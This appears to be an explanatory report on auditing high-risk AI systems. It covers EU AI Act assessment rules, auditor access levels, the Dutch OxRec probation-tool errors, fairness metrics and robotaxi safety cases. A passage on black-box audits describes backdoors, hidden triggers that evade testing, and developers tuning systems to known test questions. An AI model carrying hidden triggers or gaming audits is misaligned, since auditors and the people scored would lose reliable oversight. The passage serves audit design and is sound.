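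The auditor then simulates 20 stuck chlorine sensors during night shifts. The operators notice eight (40%) within 15 minutes, but the criterion was 90%. If the tests are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%, so chance does not plausibly explain the shortfall. The auditor finds that each night operator watches four plants, which no company procedure forbids.

Operators can also be alert even though their records are untidy. A management audit is still useful in that case, because the good results may depend on two experienced people who are about to retire.

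Niazi and colleagues argue that when public authorities use AI, governance should cover the whole process from data to action. They propose a written argument that links each claim about people's rights to its assumptions, evidence and the point in the process where someone enforces it. For a bail score, one claim might be that defendants can contest errors in their records. An auditor could test that claim by following a few complaints from start to finish.

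A notified body would have trouble examining a system in use. Annex VII lets it enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests the system, but gives it no right to enter the court or plant that uses the system. It could ask the provider for tests with human overseers, since the AI Act requires systems to allow effective oversight, but those tests would not show how a particular plant staffs its night shift.

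### Who needs an outside assessor in the EU

Most providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III will never need a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 43* divides the work like this:

| System | Who assesses it before sale or use |
|---|---|
| Reoffending scores, tools that assist judges, and safety components for road traffic, water or energy supply | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied the relevant official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
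| Biometric systems without such standards | A notified body |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires |

If a biometric system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator assesses it instead of a notified body. Robotaxis are outside Article 43 of the EU AI Act because vehicle law has its own approval procedure.

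A provider that assesses itself follows Annex VI of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies its own quality management, compares its technical documents with the legal requirements, and checks that its development process matches those documents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns the requirements into questions, such as whether a risk management system is in place and whether the training data were of high quality. A provider could answer the first question by pointing to a document. To answer the second, someone has to examine the data critically, and in a self-assessment that person works for, or answers to, the company that wants to sell the system.

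The July 2026 amendment kept this division. The European Parliament and Council replaced only one paragraph of Article 43, the one on regulated products. A manufacturer now does not need an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the product's own law allows self-assessment, the manufacturer can self-assess once it has applied standards or official specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

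Providers of biometric systems must have a notified body assess their systems while official standards are missing. Once the standards exist, providers that apply them in full can choose self-assessment instead, so the standards reduce the number of compulsory outside assessments.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses without new legislation from Parliament and the Council, though either can block the change. It must consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for more work. Capacity is a reasonable concern, because a compulsory audit would block products if no auditor were available. But self-assessment of reoffending scores could appear to prevent harm only because wrongful detentions rarely come to light.

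From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as a first among US states.

### The impact assessment and its exception

Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, public bodies and private companies that provide public services have a separate duty to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. *Recital 96* includes the administration of justice among those services, so a private company that runs probation programmes might have to make this assessment too.

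A court planning to use a reoffending score would describe:

- the process in which it will use the score
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the score is likely to affect
- the specific harms they might suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what the court will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The court must send the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale, but Article 27 does not require it to wait for approval. This assessment covers the system in use, which the provider's assessment largely misses. However, the court only has to describe human oversight, not test whether the overseers catch errors. In similar cases, it can also rely on an existing assessment by the provider, even though the provider may know nothing about how that court's judges work.

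Article 27 exempts deployers of safety components in critical infrastructure, as the law firm Freshfields explains. One defence of the exemption is that these systems mainly threaten health and safety, which the provider's risk management must already address. But Niazi and colleagues point out that technical failures in infrastructure can deny people services they have a legal right to. If software chooses which neighbourhoods lose power in an emergency, someone should ask who lives there and whether any of them depend on medical equipment at home, but Article 27 does not require the electricity company to do so.

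### The ladder of access

An auditor who can only submit test cases will find different faults from one who can also read the code or watch staff use the system on a night shift.

| Access | Faults it can reveal | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Wrong or inconsistent answers, such as different scores for defendants who differ only in address | Rare faults and the causes of known ones |
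| Logged decisions | Errors in real cases, drift, and overrides that fall mainly on one group | Anything the log omits |
| Documents | Missing tests, known faults that nobody corrected, and uses the designers never intended | Work that differs from the paperwork |
| Code and parameters | Wrong weights, hidden triggers and missing safety limits | Bad input data and misuse of the output |
| Staff interviews | Workarounds, pressure to approve cases, and alarms that staff ignore | Habits that staff do not notice or will not admit |
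| Observation on site | Rushed reviews, stop buttons that nobody can reach, and one person doing two jobs | Rare events, and behaviour when no auditor is present |

A higher level of access does not replace the ones below it. An auditor who reads every line of the dosing software still won't learn that a night operator watches four plants. Auditors also need to check interviews against logs, because a system can mislead people without their noticing, as happened to the clinicians in the knee-scan experiment.

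Market surveillance authorities can get most of these levels of access. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, they get full access to a provider's documents and data sets where their work requires it, and general product law lets them inspect premises. But they are not allowed to interfere with judicial work, so an inspector who wanted to watch judges make bail decisions would probably need the court's cooperation.

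The 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office powers to enter business premises, copy records, question staff and appoint independent auditors. These powers apply to certain systems built on general-purpose models or integrated into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office does not have these powers over a system covered because of its model if that system is used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice.

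### The case against relying on queries

An auditor with "black-box" access can only submit inputs to a system and observe its outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) reported in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that voluntary outside audits of leading AI systems had mainly used black-box access, which they argue cannot support a rigorous audit.

The number of possible inputs limits how much of a system an auditor can test. A bail score with nine factors and three possible values for each would have 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, and a computer could try them all. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. An auditor of a robotaxi's vision software can try only a tiny fraction of the possible images and has to guess which ones matter.

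If an auditor ran 3,000 randomly chosen queries and found no failure, the same calculation as for planted errors would put the failure rate for inputs of that kind below about 0.1%. The system could still have a "backdoor", a hidden trigger that makes it fail on inputs the auditor would be very unlikely to try.

Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the system's answers to them without correcting the fault. Even when the developer has not done this, the auditor may not be able to tell whether the model itself is safe or a separate filter is blocking its bad outputs.

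"White-box" access lets the auditor examine a model's parameters and internal calculations. The auditor can then work out which small changes to an input would push the output towards an error, and use them to search for failures instead of guessing. White-box access can also give better evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can at most report finding no examples of this. If no classifier can detect the user's politics in the model's internal activity, the auditor has stronger evidence that the answers do not depend on it.

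They also recommend "outside-the-box" access, which means access to information such as training data, development methods and internal test results. For example, if a robotaxi company's own tests had found problems with construction zones, an auditor could start by examining those problems.

The argument for white-box access is strongest for large neural networks, the subject of most of the evidence that Casper and colleagues cite. They also acknowledge that methods for interpreting such models are imperfect. Anyone can check the formula for a points-based bail score without special tools once its owner discloses it. The harder questions concern the court records that go into the score and the people it scores, and white-box access would not reveal either.

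### Secrecy, security and cost

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Queries produce direct evidence of what a particular system does, work on any type of model, and carry fewer risks than stronger access. The paper does not settle when auditors need more access, so it is compatible with much of Casper and colleagues' argument. It assumes that a system responds to an auditor as it would in practice, which is doubtful if the developer has prepared for the test.

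Companies have good reasons to worry about giving auditors stronger access. A leaked model could give competitors a product that was expensive to build, or let someone misuse it. Details of a power grid's software could help an attacker. Deeper audits also need specialists and time, and Langer and colleagues note that testing human overseers takes expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction as well as software.

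Casper and colleagues describe several ways to limit leaks:

- A remote interface runs the auditor's tests on the model without letting them copy its parameters.
- The auditor develops tests on a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs them on the real ones.
- The auditor works in a secure room at the company's premises.
- Contracts and laws punish leaks and forbid conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

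On-site inspection already works in fields with more dangerous secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to roughly the level that a company's own employees pose. That is plausible for a secure room but less certain for remote interfaces, because some combinations of results could let an auditor reconstruct the model's parameters.

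Audits are still expensive, though better access can save some work. An auditor who receives the developer's testing code does not have to spend weeks rebuilding it. A water company could also negotiate audit rights before buying the software, while the vendor still wants the sale.

Under EU law, a notified body can examine a model's parameters only if this is necessary for the assessment and all other reasonable methods have proved insufficient. Regulators face similar conditions before they can see source code. These limits protect trade secrets, but they make hidden faults harder to find. If queries and documents reveal nothing suspicious, the auditor may struggle to justify a request to look further, even though a hidden fault would produce the same result.

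For neural networks in critical-risk systems, it would make more sense to let auditors examine the model in a secure room by default and let the provider object to specific requests. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling these objections. Auditing a simple score would need less elaborate arrangements.

### One finished standard

Auditors also need criteria, and most of these are still missing in the EU. A "harmonised standard" is a European technical standard that the Commission requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

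The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard was available, and the rest were still in development.

That standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers, as BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader set of standards that is not specific to any industry. EN 18286 includes measures on human oversight, but as part of how a provider manages its work. A provider can follow it without showing that a court's judges or a plant's operators catch errors.

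ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and organisations can already be certified against it. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* discusses it alongside EN 18286. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a certificate creates no legal presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. Better auditors would make the certificates more reliable, but the certificates would still cover only the management system.

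The remaining standards will influence which errors an assessor looks for, so their development matters to people outside the industry. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the organisations write them. A defendants' group would find it hard to object to a weak test for reoffending scores if it could not see the test until the standard was finished.

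### What an auditor can certify without criteria

In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues propose auditing systems against measurable pass-or-fail rules. Their model is financial auditing. After the United States introduced common accounting principles in 1973, the securities regulator required public companies to adopt them within 18 months. Outside auditors could then check every company against the same rules, although frauds such as Enron still occurred.

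Pass-or-fail rules suit questions such as whether a log records the software version. They can also work for human oversight, but only after someone decides how many missed errors are acceptable. Falco and colleagues suggest a national oversight board for each industry to settle disputed cases. Such a board could also set the limits on missed errors, since a bail score and a chlorine controller need different ones.

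Until such limits exist, an auditor can report facts. At the water company, the auditor could report that operators noticed 8 of 20 simulated faults within 15 minutes, and describe the shifts, faults and software version in the test. The auditor could also report that the company failed its own 90% criterion, as long as they make clear that the company chose that figure, because a company that expected a poor result could have set the criterion at 30% and passed.

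A notified body has to judge a system as well as report facts about it. The Act's requirements bind providers even where no standard explains them, so the body must decide whether people can "effectively" oversee a biometric system and then grant or refuse the certificate. Another body could reasonably decide differently about the same system, which makes the written reasons especially useful, but Annex VII doesn't require the body to send them to anyone except the provider.

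## A step-by-step audit of a reoffending-risk tool

For seven years, Dutch probation officers used risk scores from OxRec, a tool that estimates how likely a suspect or convicted person is to reoffend. The scores had never worked as the tool's designers intended. Government inspectors discovered the faults when they read OxRec's code, and described them in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), published by the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid in February 2026. The Inspectorate belongs to the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, which is also responsible for probation, but it is independent of the university that developed OxRec and of the three probation organisations that use it.

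### How OxRec works

Probation officers advise prosecutors, judges and the prison service, for example on whether a suspect needs treatment or should stay away from a certain place. An officer first collects information about the person's housing, work, relationships and criminal history, then answers OxRec's 13 questions. The probation service used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

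OxRec estimates the chance of any new offence and of a violent one. It also places the person in a category for each:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new offence within two years | Below 30% | 30% to 49% | 50% or more |
| A violent offence within two years | Below 10% | 10% to 29% | 30% or more |

Researchers at Oxford University created the tool in 2016 from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. They used Cox regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each factor is linked to how soon people reoffend. Each answer adds a positive or negative weight to the person's total. For violent reoffending, the weight is 0.4117 for drug misuse and −1.364 for being a woman. In a Cox model, a weight of *w* multiplies the rate of reoffending by *e*^*w*, so drug misuse raises that rate by about half and being a woman cuts it to about a quarter.

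### What the inspectors examined

The inspectors worked from January to October 2025. They listed seven algorithms that the service used and chose the four that predict reoffending: OxRec and three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. They then gathered five kinds of evidence:

1. They read the scientific studies behind the tools, the service's policies and its training material.
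2. They compared the source code with the published formulas, and used the version history to date any errors.
3. They interviewed managers, privacy officers, software staff, trainers and five probation officers. They also spoke to the Dutch data protection authority, the national human rights institute and Gijs van Dijck, a law professor who had criticised OxRec in 2020.
4. They obtained figures on how often officers used each tool and how often their final judgment matched its output.
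5. They simulated OxRec with and without its faults.

### Three errors in the code

| What the software did | What it should have done | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners | Used each formula for its own group | Too low for prisoners, too high for everyone else |
| Treated people imprisoned for less than six months as non-prisoners | Treated them as prisoners | None, because of the swap |
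| Gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 for general reoffending | Used a weight of 0.571 | Too low for people with drug problems |

The version history showed that all three errors dated from 2018, when the service began using OxRec.

Prisoners and non-prisoners need different formulas because they reoffend at different rates. Nearly half of Dutch ex-prisoners come back into contact with the justice system within two years, compared with about 34% of people given community service or probation supervision, according to EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026).

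The second error, in the six-month rule, was harmless only because the first error, the swapped formulas, cancelled it out. The software put short-term prisoners in the wrong group and then applied the wrong formula for that group, which happened to be the right one for them. Correcting the swap alone would have given these prisoners the wrong formula for the first time. The government's response, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), says the service corrected the swap in autumn 2025. It does not say whether the service corrected the six-month rule at the same time, but it promises a full check of the software before anyone uses OxRec again.

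Even the small error in the drug weight could change someone's category. In a standard Cox model, the correct weight multiplies the rate of reoffending by 1.77 and the wrong one by 1.67. A person with a drug problem whose risk should have been exactly 50% would have scored about 48% and been rated "medium" instead of "high".

Someone could have detected the swap by working out a few invented cases by hand and comparing the answers with the software's. The inspectors found that the service had too few software tests to catch the errors.

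### A formula fitted to other people

OxRec would have had problems even with perfect code. Its weights come from data on people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, but the Dutch service also used it for suspects who had not been convicted.

Before the launch, the developers tested OxRec on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. It greatly overestimated their risk, so the developers lowered everyone's result in the same way but did not recalculate the weights. If drug misuse mattered more in the Netherlands than in Sweden, for instance, the adjustment would not have corrected for that.

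The definitions of 11 of the 13 factors had also changed. In the Swedish data, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children, which may not predict reoffending in the same way.

Two of the original factors were missing altogether. The service left out migration background because using it would have been direct discrimination. The software instead gave everyone 30.75% of that factor's weight, because that was the share of the Swedish prisoners who had a migration background. Severe mental illness, such as psychosis, was missing from the Dutch test data, so the tool scored everyone as not having it, and officers had no way to enter it. An officer who knew that a client had psychosis could allow for it only if they also knew that the score left it out.

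Filling gaps like this can work when researchers want an average for a large group, but it produces errors for individuals. The usual remedy is to remove the factor and recalculate all the other weights. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid notes that the service could have done this with the data it had collected since 2018.

### Ranking people and predicting rates

Counting correct predictions is a poor way to judge a risk tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC) instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

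Suppose two people who reoffended had scores of 50% and 35%, and two who did not had scores of 40% and 20%. There are four ways to pair a reoffender with a non-reoffender. The reoffender has the higher score in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

OxRec had the same AUC in Sweden. In the Dutch test it fell to 0.68, so the tool put 32 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order, up from 25. The inspectors describe an AUC between 0.6 and 0.7 as "limited" and one between 0.7 and 0.8 as "reasonable".

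An AUC of 0.68 is ordinary for the field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six American pretrial tools, including the PSA, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. In another review, of nine sentencing tools, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. In an older analysis of 68 studies, AUCs averaged 0.66 for general offending, 0.72 for violence and 0.74 for sexual offences. A typical tool therefore ranks people better than chance but makes many mistakes about individuals.

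Calibration is a separate test. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people it scores at a 20% risk will reoffend. Halving every score would ruin the calibration without changing the AUC, because everyone would stay in the same order. Very few studies of these tools report calibration, even though a judge who reads "36%" in a report needs the number itself to be right.

The swap shows why both tests matter. If the two formulas differ only in how high they set everyone's risk, swapping them doesn't change how people rank within each group. A study of prisoners alone would then have found the usual AUC and missed the error, but a calibration check would have shown prisoners reoffending more often than predicted.

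The 0.68 also applies only to the formula. The developers had calculated it before the service introduced OxRec, so nobody knew how well the faulty software that officers used ranked people.

The inspectors found no errors in how the software calculated individual scores for the three sexual-offence tools, but only one of the tools, STATIC-99R, had been tested in the Netherlands, and that test did not cover calibration. STATIC-99R's "high" category starts at a 19.6% risk, and officers saw only the category. An officer used to OxRec, where "high" means at least 50% for general reoffending, could easily have misread it.

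### What "21% of cases" means

The inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, to estimate how often the faults put someone in the wrong category. They calculated the result for each combination twice, first with the developers' formula and then the way the service's software did.

| Category from the faulty software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
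|---|---|---|
| Same as the intended formula | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The faults mattered less for violent reoffending because its formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners are more alike. The simulation could not include the effect of the changed definitions. It also treated the intended formula as correct, although that formula makes many wrong predictions of its own.

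These figures, explained in the report's Appendix B, are shares of combinations, not of people. The simulation weights every combination equally, whether it describes thousands of clients or none. If a tool had only four possible combinations and the software got one wrong, the simulation would report an error rate of 25%. But if 70% of clients had that combination, the real error rate would be 70%.

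The direction of the errors is just as uncertain. In the simulation, the faults understated the general risk in 75% of combinations. OxRec sorts time in prison into four bands, and the swap made scores too low in the three bands for stays of six months or longer. Those three bands should account for three-quarters of all combinations, which may explain the 75%. If most real clients had spent little or no time in prison, OxRec could have overstated risk more often than it understated it.

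Public statements did not preserve this distinction. The press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), refers to errors in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations", and the ministry told parliament of errors in 21% of "cases". The press release does not explain its higher figure. The figure might be the share of combinations with a wrong category for either type of reoffending, which must lie between 21% and 27%, but that would still not be a share of recommendations.

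If the service has kept its clients' answers, it could get a better estimate by running them through both versions of the tool and counting the people whose category changes. This would show how many people the swap and the wrong drug weight affected, but not the effect of severe mental illness, because nobody entered that information.

### Why officers did not catch it

The service describes OxRec as a "mirror" that officers hold up to their own judgment. The service's entry in a public list of government algorithms, Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, states that there is always meaningful human intervention. The service's training material told officers they could disagree with the tool.

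A training podcast, however, told officers that their own judgment was as reliable as a coin toss, and encouraged them in some situations to move towards the tool's result when the two differed. The software displayed the score and then immediately asked for a final judgment, which could lead officers to stay close to that number. It did not show which answers had raised or lowered the score. Officers who disagreed with the score had to give reasons.

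The inspectors interviewed five officers. Some said OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, or could settle a doubtful case. Others said they still had to justify their conclusions fully and could depart from the score. Five interviews are too few to establish which view was more common.

Officers' final judgments matched OxRec 78% of the time. As with the bail recommendations in Dane County, this does not show how often they would have reached the same judgment without the tool. A study by the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam found that the score and the person's criminal history had the most influence on officers' judgments, but concluded that the score was not decisive.

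Even a sceptical officer would have struggled to notice the faults. The average error for general reoffending was about five or six percentage points, and a score of 41% looks as plausible as one of 36%. Officers often never learn whether a client reoffended. At the rate of use in 2023 and 2024, they would have filled in OxRec some 300,000 times before the service corrected the swap. Case overrides offer little protection against an error spread over so many plausible-looking scores.

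### Did anyone receive a different sentence?

The inspectors did not examine whether wrong scores changed probation advice, or whether changed advice led to different sentences. They did find 97 published judgments that mention an OxRec estimate, and Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal memo to the minister responsible, acknowledges that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to detain a suspect before trial.

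A member of parliament asked whether anyone was known to have received a heavier punishment that was demonstrably unjustified because of an algorithm. State Secretary Van Bruggen answered no (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*). That is weak reassurance, because the ministry also maintains that nobody can reconstruct what officers would have advised if the score had been correct.

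The ministry is right that a past judgment cannot be redone. But the service could look for clients whose category was wrong and whose officer had agreed with it, then ask a different officer to reassess the file without the score. This would identify people whose cases deserve another look, starting with anyone still in prison, though it would not prove what the first officer would have written without the score.

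### Is OxRec an AI system?

The probation service told the inspectors that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning while in use. The inspectors disagreed. Under the AI Act's definition, a system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to. The more important test is whether it infers how to produce its output, and OxRec's weights were learned from data. The inspectors did not count the three sexual-offence tools as AI, because people had devised their scoring rules.

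On this reading, the law can treat two tools that both add up points differently because of how their designers chose the points. The inspectors' reading fits the text better than the service's, though the result may seem arbitrary to the person being scored. The service might have a stronger argument in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition, which exclude some very simple prediction systems. Their examples include systems that just predict a past average, but OxRec does considerably more than that.

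If OxRec is AI, it is also high-risk, and the service must meet most of the Act's requirements by 2 August 2030. The inspectors decided that OxRec did not fall under the ban on predicting crime from profiling alone, because the officer's final assessment also draws on other information. The tool's legality therefore depends partly on the officer's independent judgment, which the inspectors thought was at risk.

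### From the first warning to the pause

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The service begins using OxRec |
| 2020 | Van Dijck warns that its neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling |
| July 2025 | The inspectors warn the directors of the probation organisations |
| Autumn 2025 | The service corrects the swapped formulas |
| December 2025 | The inspectors deliver their final report |
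| 12 February 2026 | The ministry publishes the report, and the service pauses OxRec |

The inspectors thought it logical to repair all the coding faults as soon as possible, or to stop using the tool temporarily if repairs would take too long. They had not studied how stopping would affect the service's work, which the service told them would be very disruptive. In Struijs and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), Van Bruggen later defended the seven-month delay, saying that so many officers needed new working arrangements and that an earlier pause would not have been responsible.

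Officers now rely on their structured assessment without OxRec, with safeguards such as review by a colleague. Preparing this change for thousands of reports a month takes some time. It would have taken much less time to add a note for judges to each report that the percentage was unreliable. Based on the usual rate, officers completed about 25,000 more OxRec assessments between the warning and the pause, some of them after the swap had been corrected.

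The service accepted all the recommendations and wants to bring OxRec back once it has made the improvements. According to OxRec's register entry, last changed on 16 February 2026, the tool is "in development" and the service is repeating the Dutch validation. The ministry promised parliament a progress letter in autumn 2026. By early December, neither the letter nor any announcement of the tool's return appeared to be public.

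One open question is whether the tool should keep using neighbourhood score and income. The Dutch human rights institute regards both as likely stand-ins for race or nationality, and accepts their use only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve the tool. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the service had not met those conditions. The service had defended the neighbourhood score on the grounds that it changes the result by only 0 to 2% on average, but a factor with so little effect is unlikely to improve the predictions substantially. Van Bruggen accepts that ignoring such factors could make estimates less realistic, and says the service will remove them only if they cause unjustified unequal treatment.

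### Two audits without inside access

In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, the commercial tool at issue in *Loomis*. ProPublica's reporters could not see the formula. They used public-records law to get the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and compared the scores with those people's later criminal records.

Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with the same risk rating reoffended at similar rates. Of those rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

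Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, had less information when it examined RisCanvi in 2024. Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi to estimate risks such as violence and reoffending, and its results inform decisions about leave and parole. Eticas relied on interviews and public data. It concluded that people affected by RisCanvi know little about it, and that the tool might be neither reliable nor fair. However, Eticas did not have the formula or a full set of individual scores, so it could not easily tell whether an apparent problem came from the tool or from missing data.

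The Dutch inspectors could date an error to the year it entered the code, which neither of these audits could have done. But they did not compare OxRec's predictions with what happened to the people it scored, or compare its error rates across ethnic groups. ProPublica did both for COMPAS from outside. The same method might have shown that prisoners reoffended more often than OxRec predicted, but not why.

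Outsiders could also have found the swap by recalculating a client's score. The developers had published OxRec's formula, and the service sent each client's result to the client, the prosecutor and the judge. A defence lawyer who also had the client's 13 answers could have worked out the correct score and seen that the software wasn't following the formula.

### Why fairness measures conflict

ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures were both correct, but they measured different things. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot make all of these measures equal across the groups.

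Three measures are enough to show the problem. Precision is the share of people flagged as high-risk who go on to reoffend. The detection rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. Suppose a tool has 60% precision and a 70% detection rate in each of two groups of 3,000 people, but half of Group A reoffends and only 30% of Group B does.

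| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,500 | 900 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70%) | 1,050 | 630 |
| Total flagged, at 60% precision | 1,750 | 1,050 |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 700 | 420 |
| All non-reoffenders | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

The tool treats the groups identically on two measures, yet a person in Group A who would never have reoffended is more than twice as likely to get a wrong "high-risk" label. The general formula is:

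false positive rate = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *t*

Here *b* is the share of the group that reoffends (the base rate), *v* is the precision and *t* is the detection rate. If *v* and *t* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, the false positive rates must differ too. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool produces no false positives.

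Making the two groups match on one measure shifts the gap to another. To bring Group A's false positive rate down to 20% while keeping precision at 60%, the tool could flag only 30% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 70% in Group B. More people would then be victims of crimes committed by members of Group A, and some of those victims would probably belong to Group A too.

The measure to prioritize depends on how the score is used. A judge who relies on a "high risk" label needs its precision to be similar across groups. A defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, especially if a high score can lead to jail. The base rates are also open to dispute because they usually count arrests or convictions, which depend partly on where police look. A tool can therefore appear well calibrated even though the records used to check it are skewed.

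An auditor therefore cannot certify a score as simply "fair", but can report all three measures for each group. The court or the legislature can decide beforehand which gaps it will accept. The Dutch service could make this comparison for OxRec while it repeats the validation, although it would need data on clients' migration background.

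## Auditing physical safety in vehicles and infrastructure

An auditor of physical safety has to judge whether a company has good reasons to believe that its system will work. The Dutch inspectors could check OxRec's code against a published formula, but no formula gives the correct steering and braking for every street, and a plant's emergency shutdown may go unused for years.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

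A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its claims are statements that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops for school buses". The evidence includes test results, logs and engineering analysis, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claims. For example, a thousand successful stops in daylight support a claim about night driving only if someone also shows that the cameras work well enough in the dark.

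The auditor's job is to look for "defeaters", facts that would make a claim false even if every document behind it is accurate. The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they tend to collect support for it. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

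### A small safety case: losing the connection

Suppose a robotaxi company claims that if a car loses its connection to remote staff, it reaches a safe state without their help. That claim depends on four smaller ones, each with its own evidence and a possible reason to doubt it.

| Smaller claim | Evidence the company offers | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car notices the loss within two seconds | Engineers cut the link 300 times, and the car noticed every time | The link slows down without failing, so the car keeps waiting for an answer |
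| The car can drive to a stopping place alone | It did so in all 300 tests | On some routes, it needs map data that arrives over the same link |
| The place is safe | The log records 300 successful stops | The log counts any stop as a success, even one on a railway crossing |
| The car stays safe until someone collects it | The company has a contract with a recovery firm | A blackout disconnects hundreds of cars at once |

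The number of tests also limits how low a failure rate the audit can show. By the same calculation as for planted errors, 300 tests without a failure put the rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. If each of 3,000 cars lost its connection once a week, a 1% failure rate would still mean 30 dangerous stops a week. Auditors would need about 9,000 tests without a failure to show that the fleet would have no more than one a week.

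*ADS* (2026), a paper from the engineering association SAE, pointed out that a draft UN reporting rule did not cover cars that reached their safe state but stopped in an unsafe place. Under that wording, a company could truthfully report no failures even if its cars had stopped on railway crossings.

### UL 4600 and the UN regulation

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products. The American standards organisation UL published it in 2020, with Koopman as lead author. It lists the subjects and hazards a safety case must address, which makes omissions easier to spot. It also calls for "safety performance indicators", measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the vehicles are in use. For the connection claim, one indicator might be the share of disconnected cars that stop in a traffic lane.

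UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but the assessor can work for the company if they are sufficiently separate from the developers. A company can therefore conform to UL 4600 without an external audit. The standard also does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular road tests.

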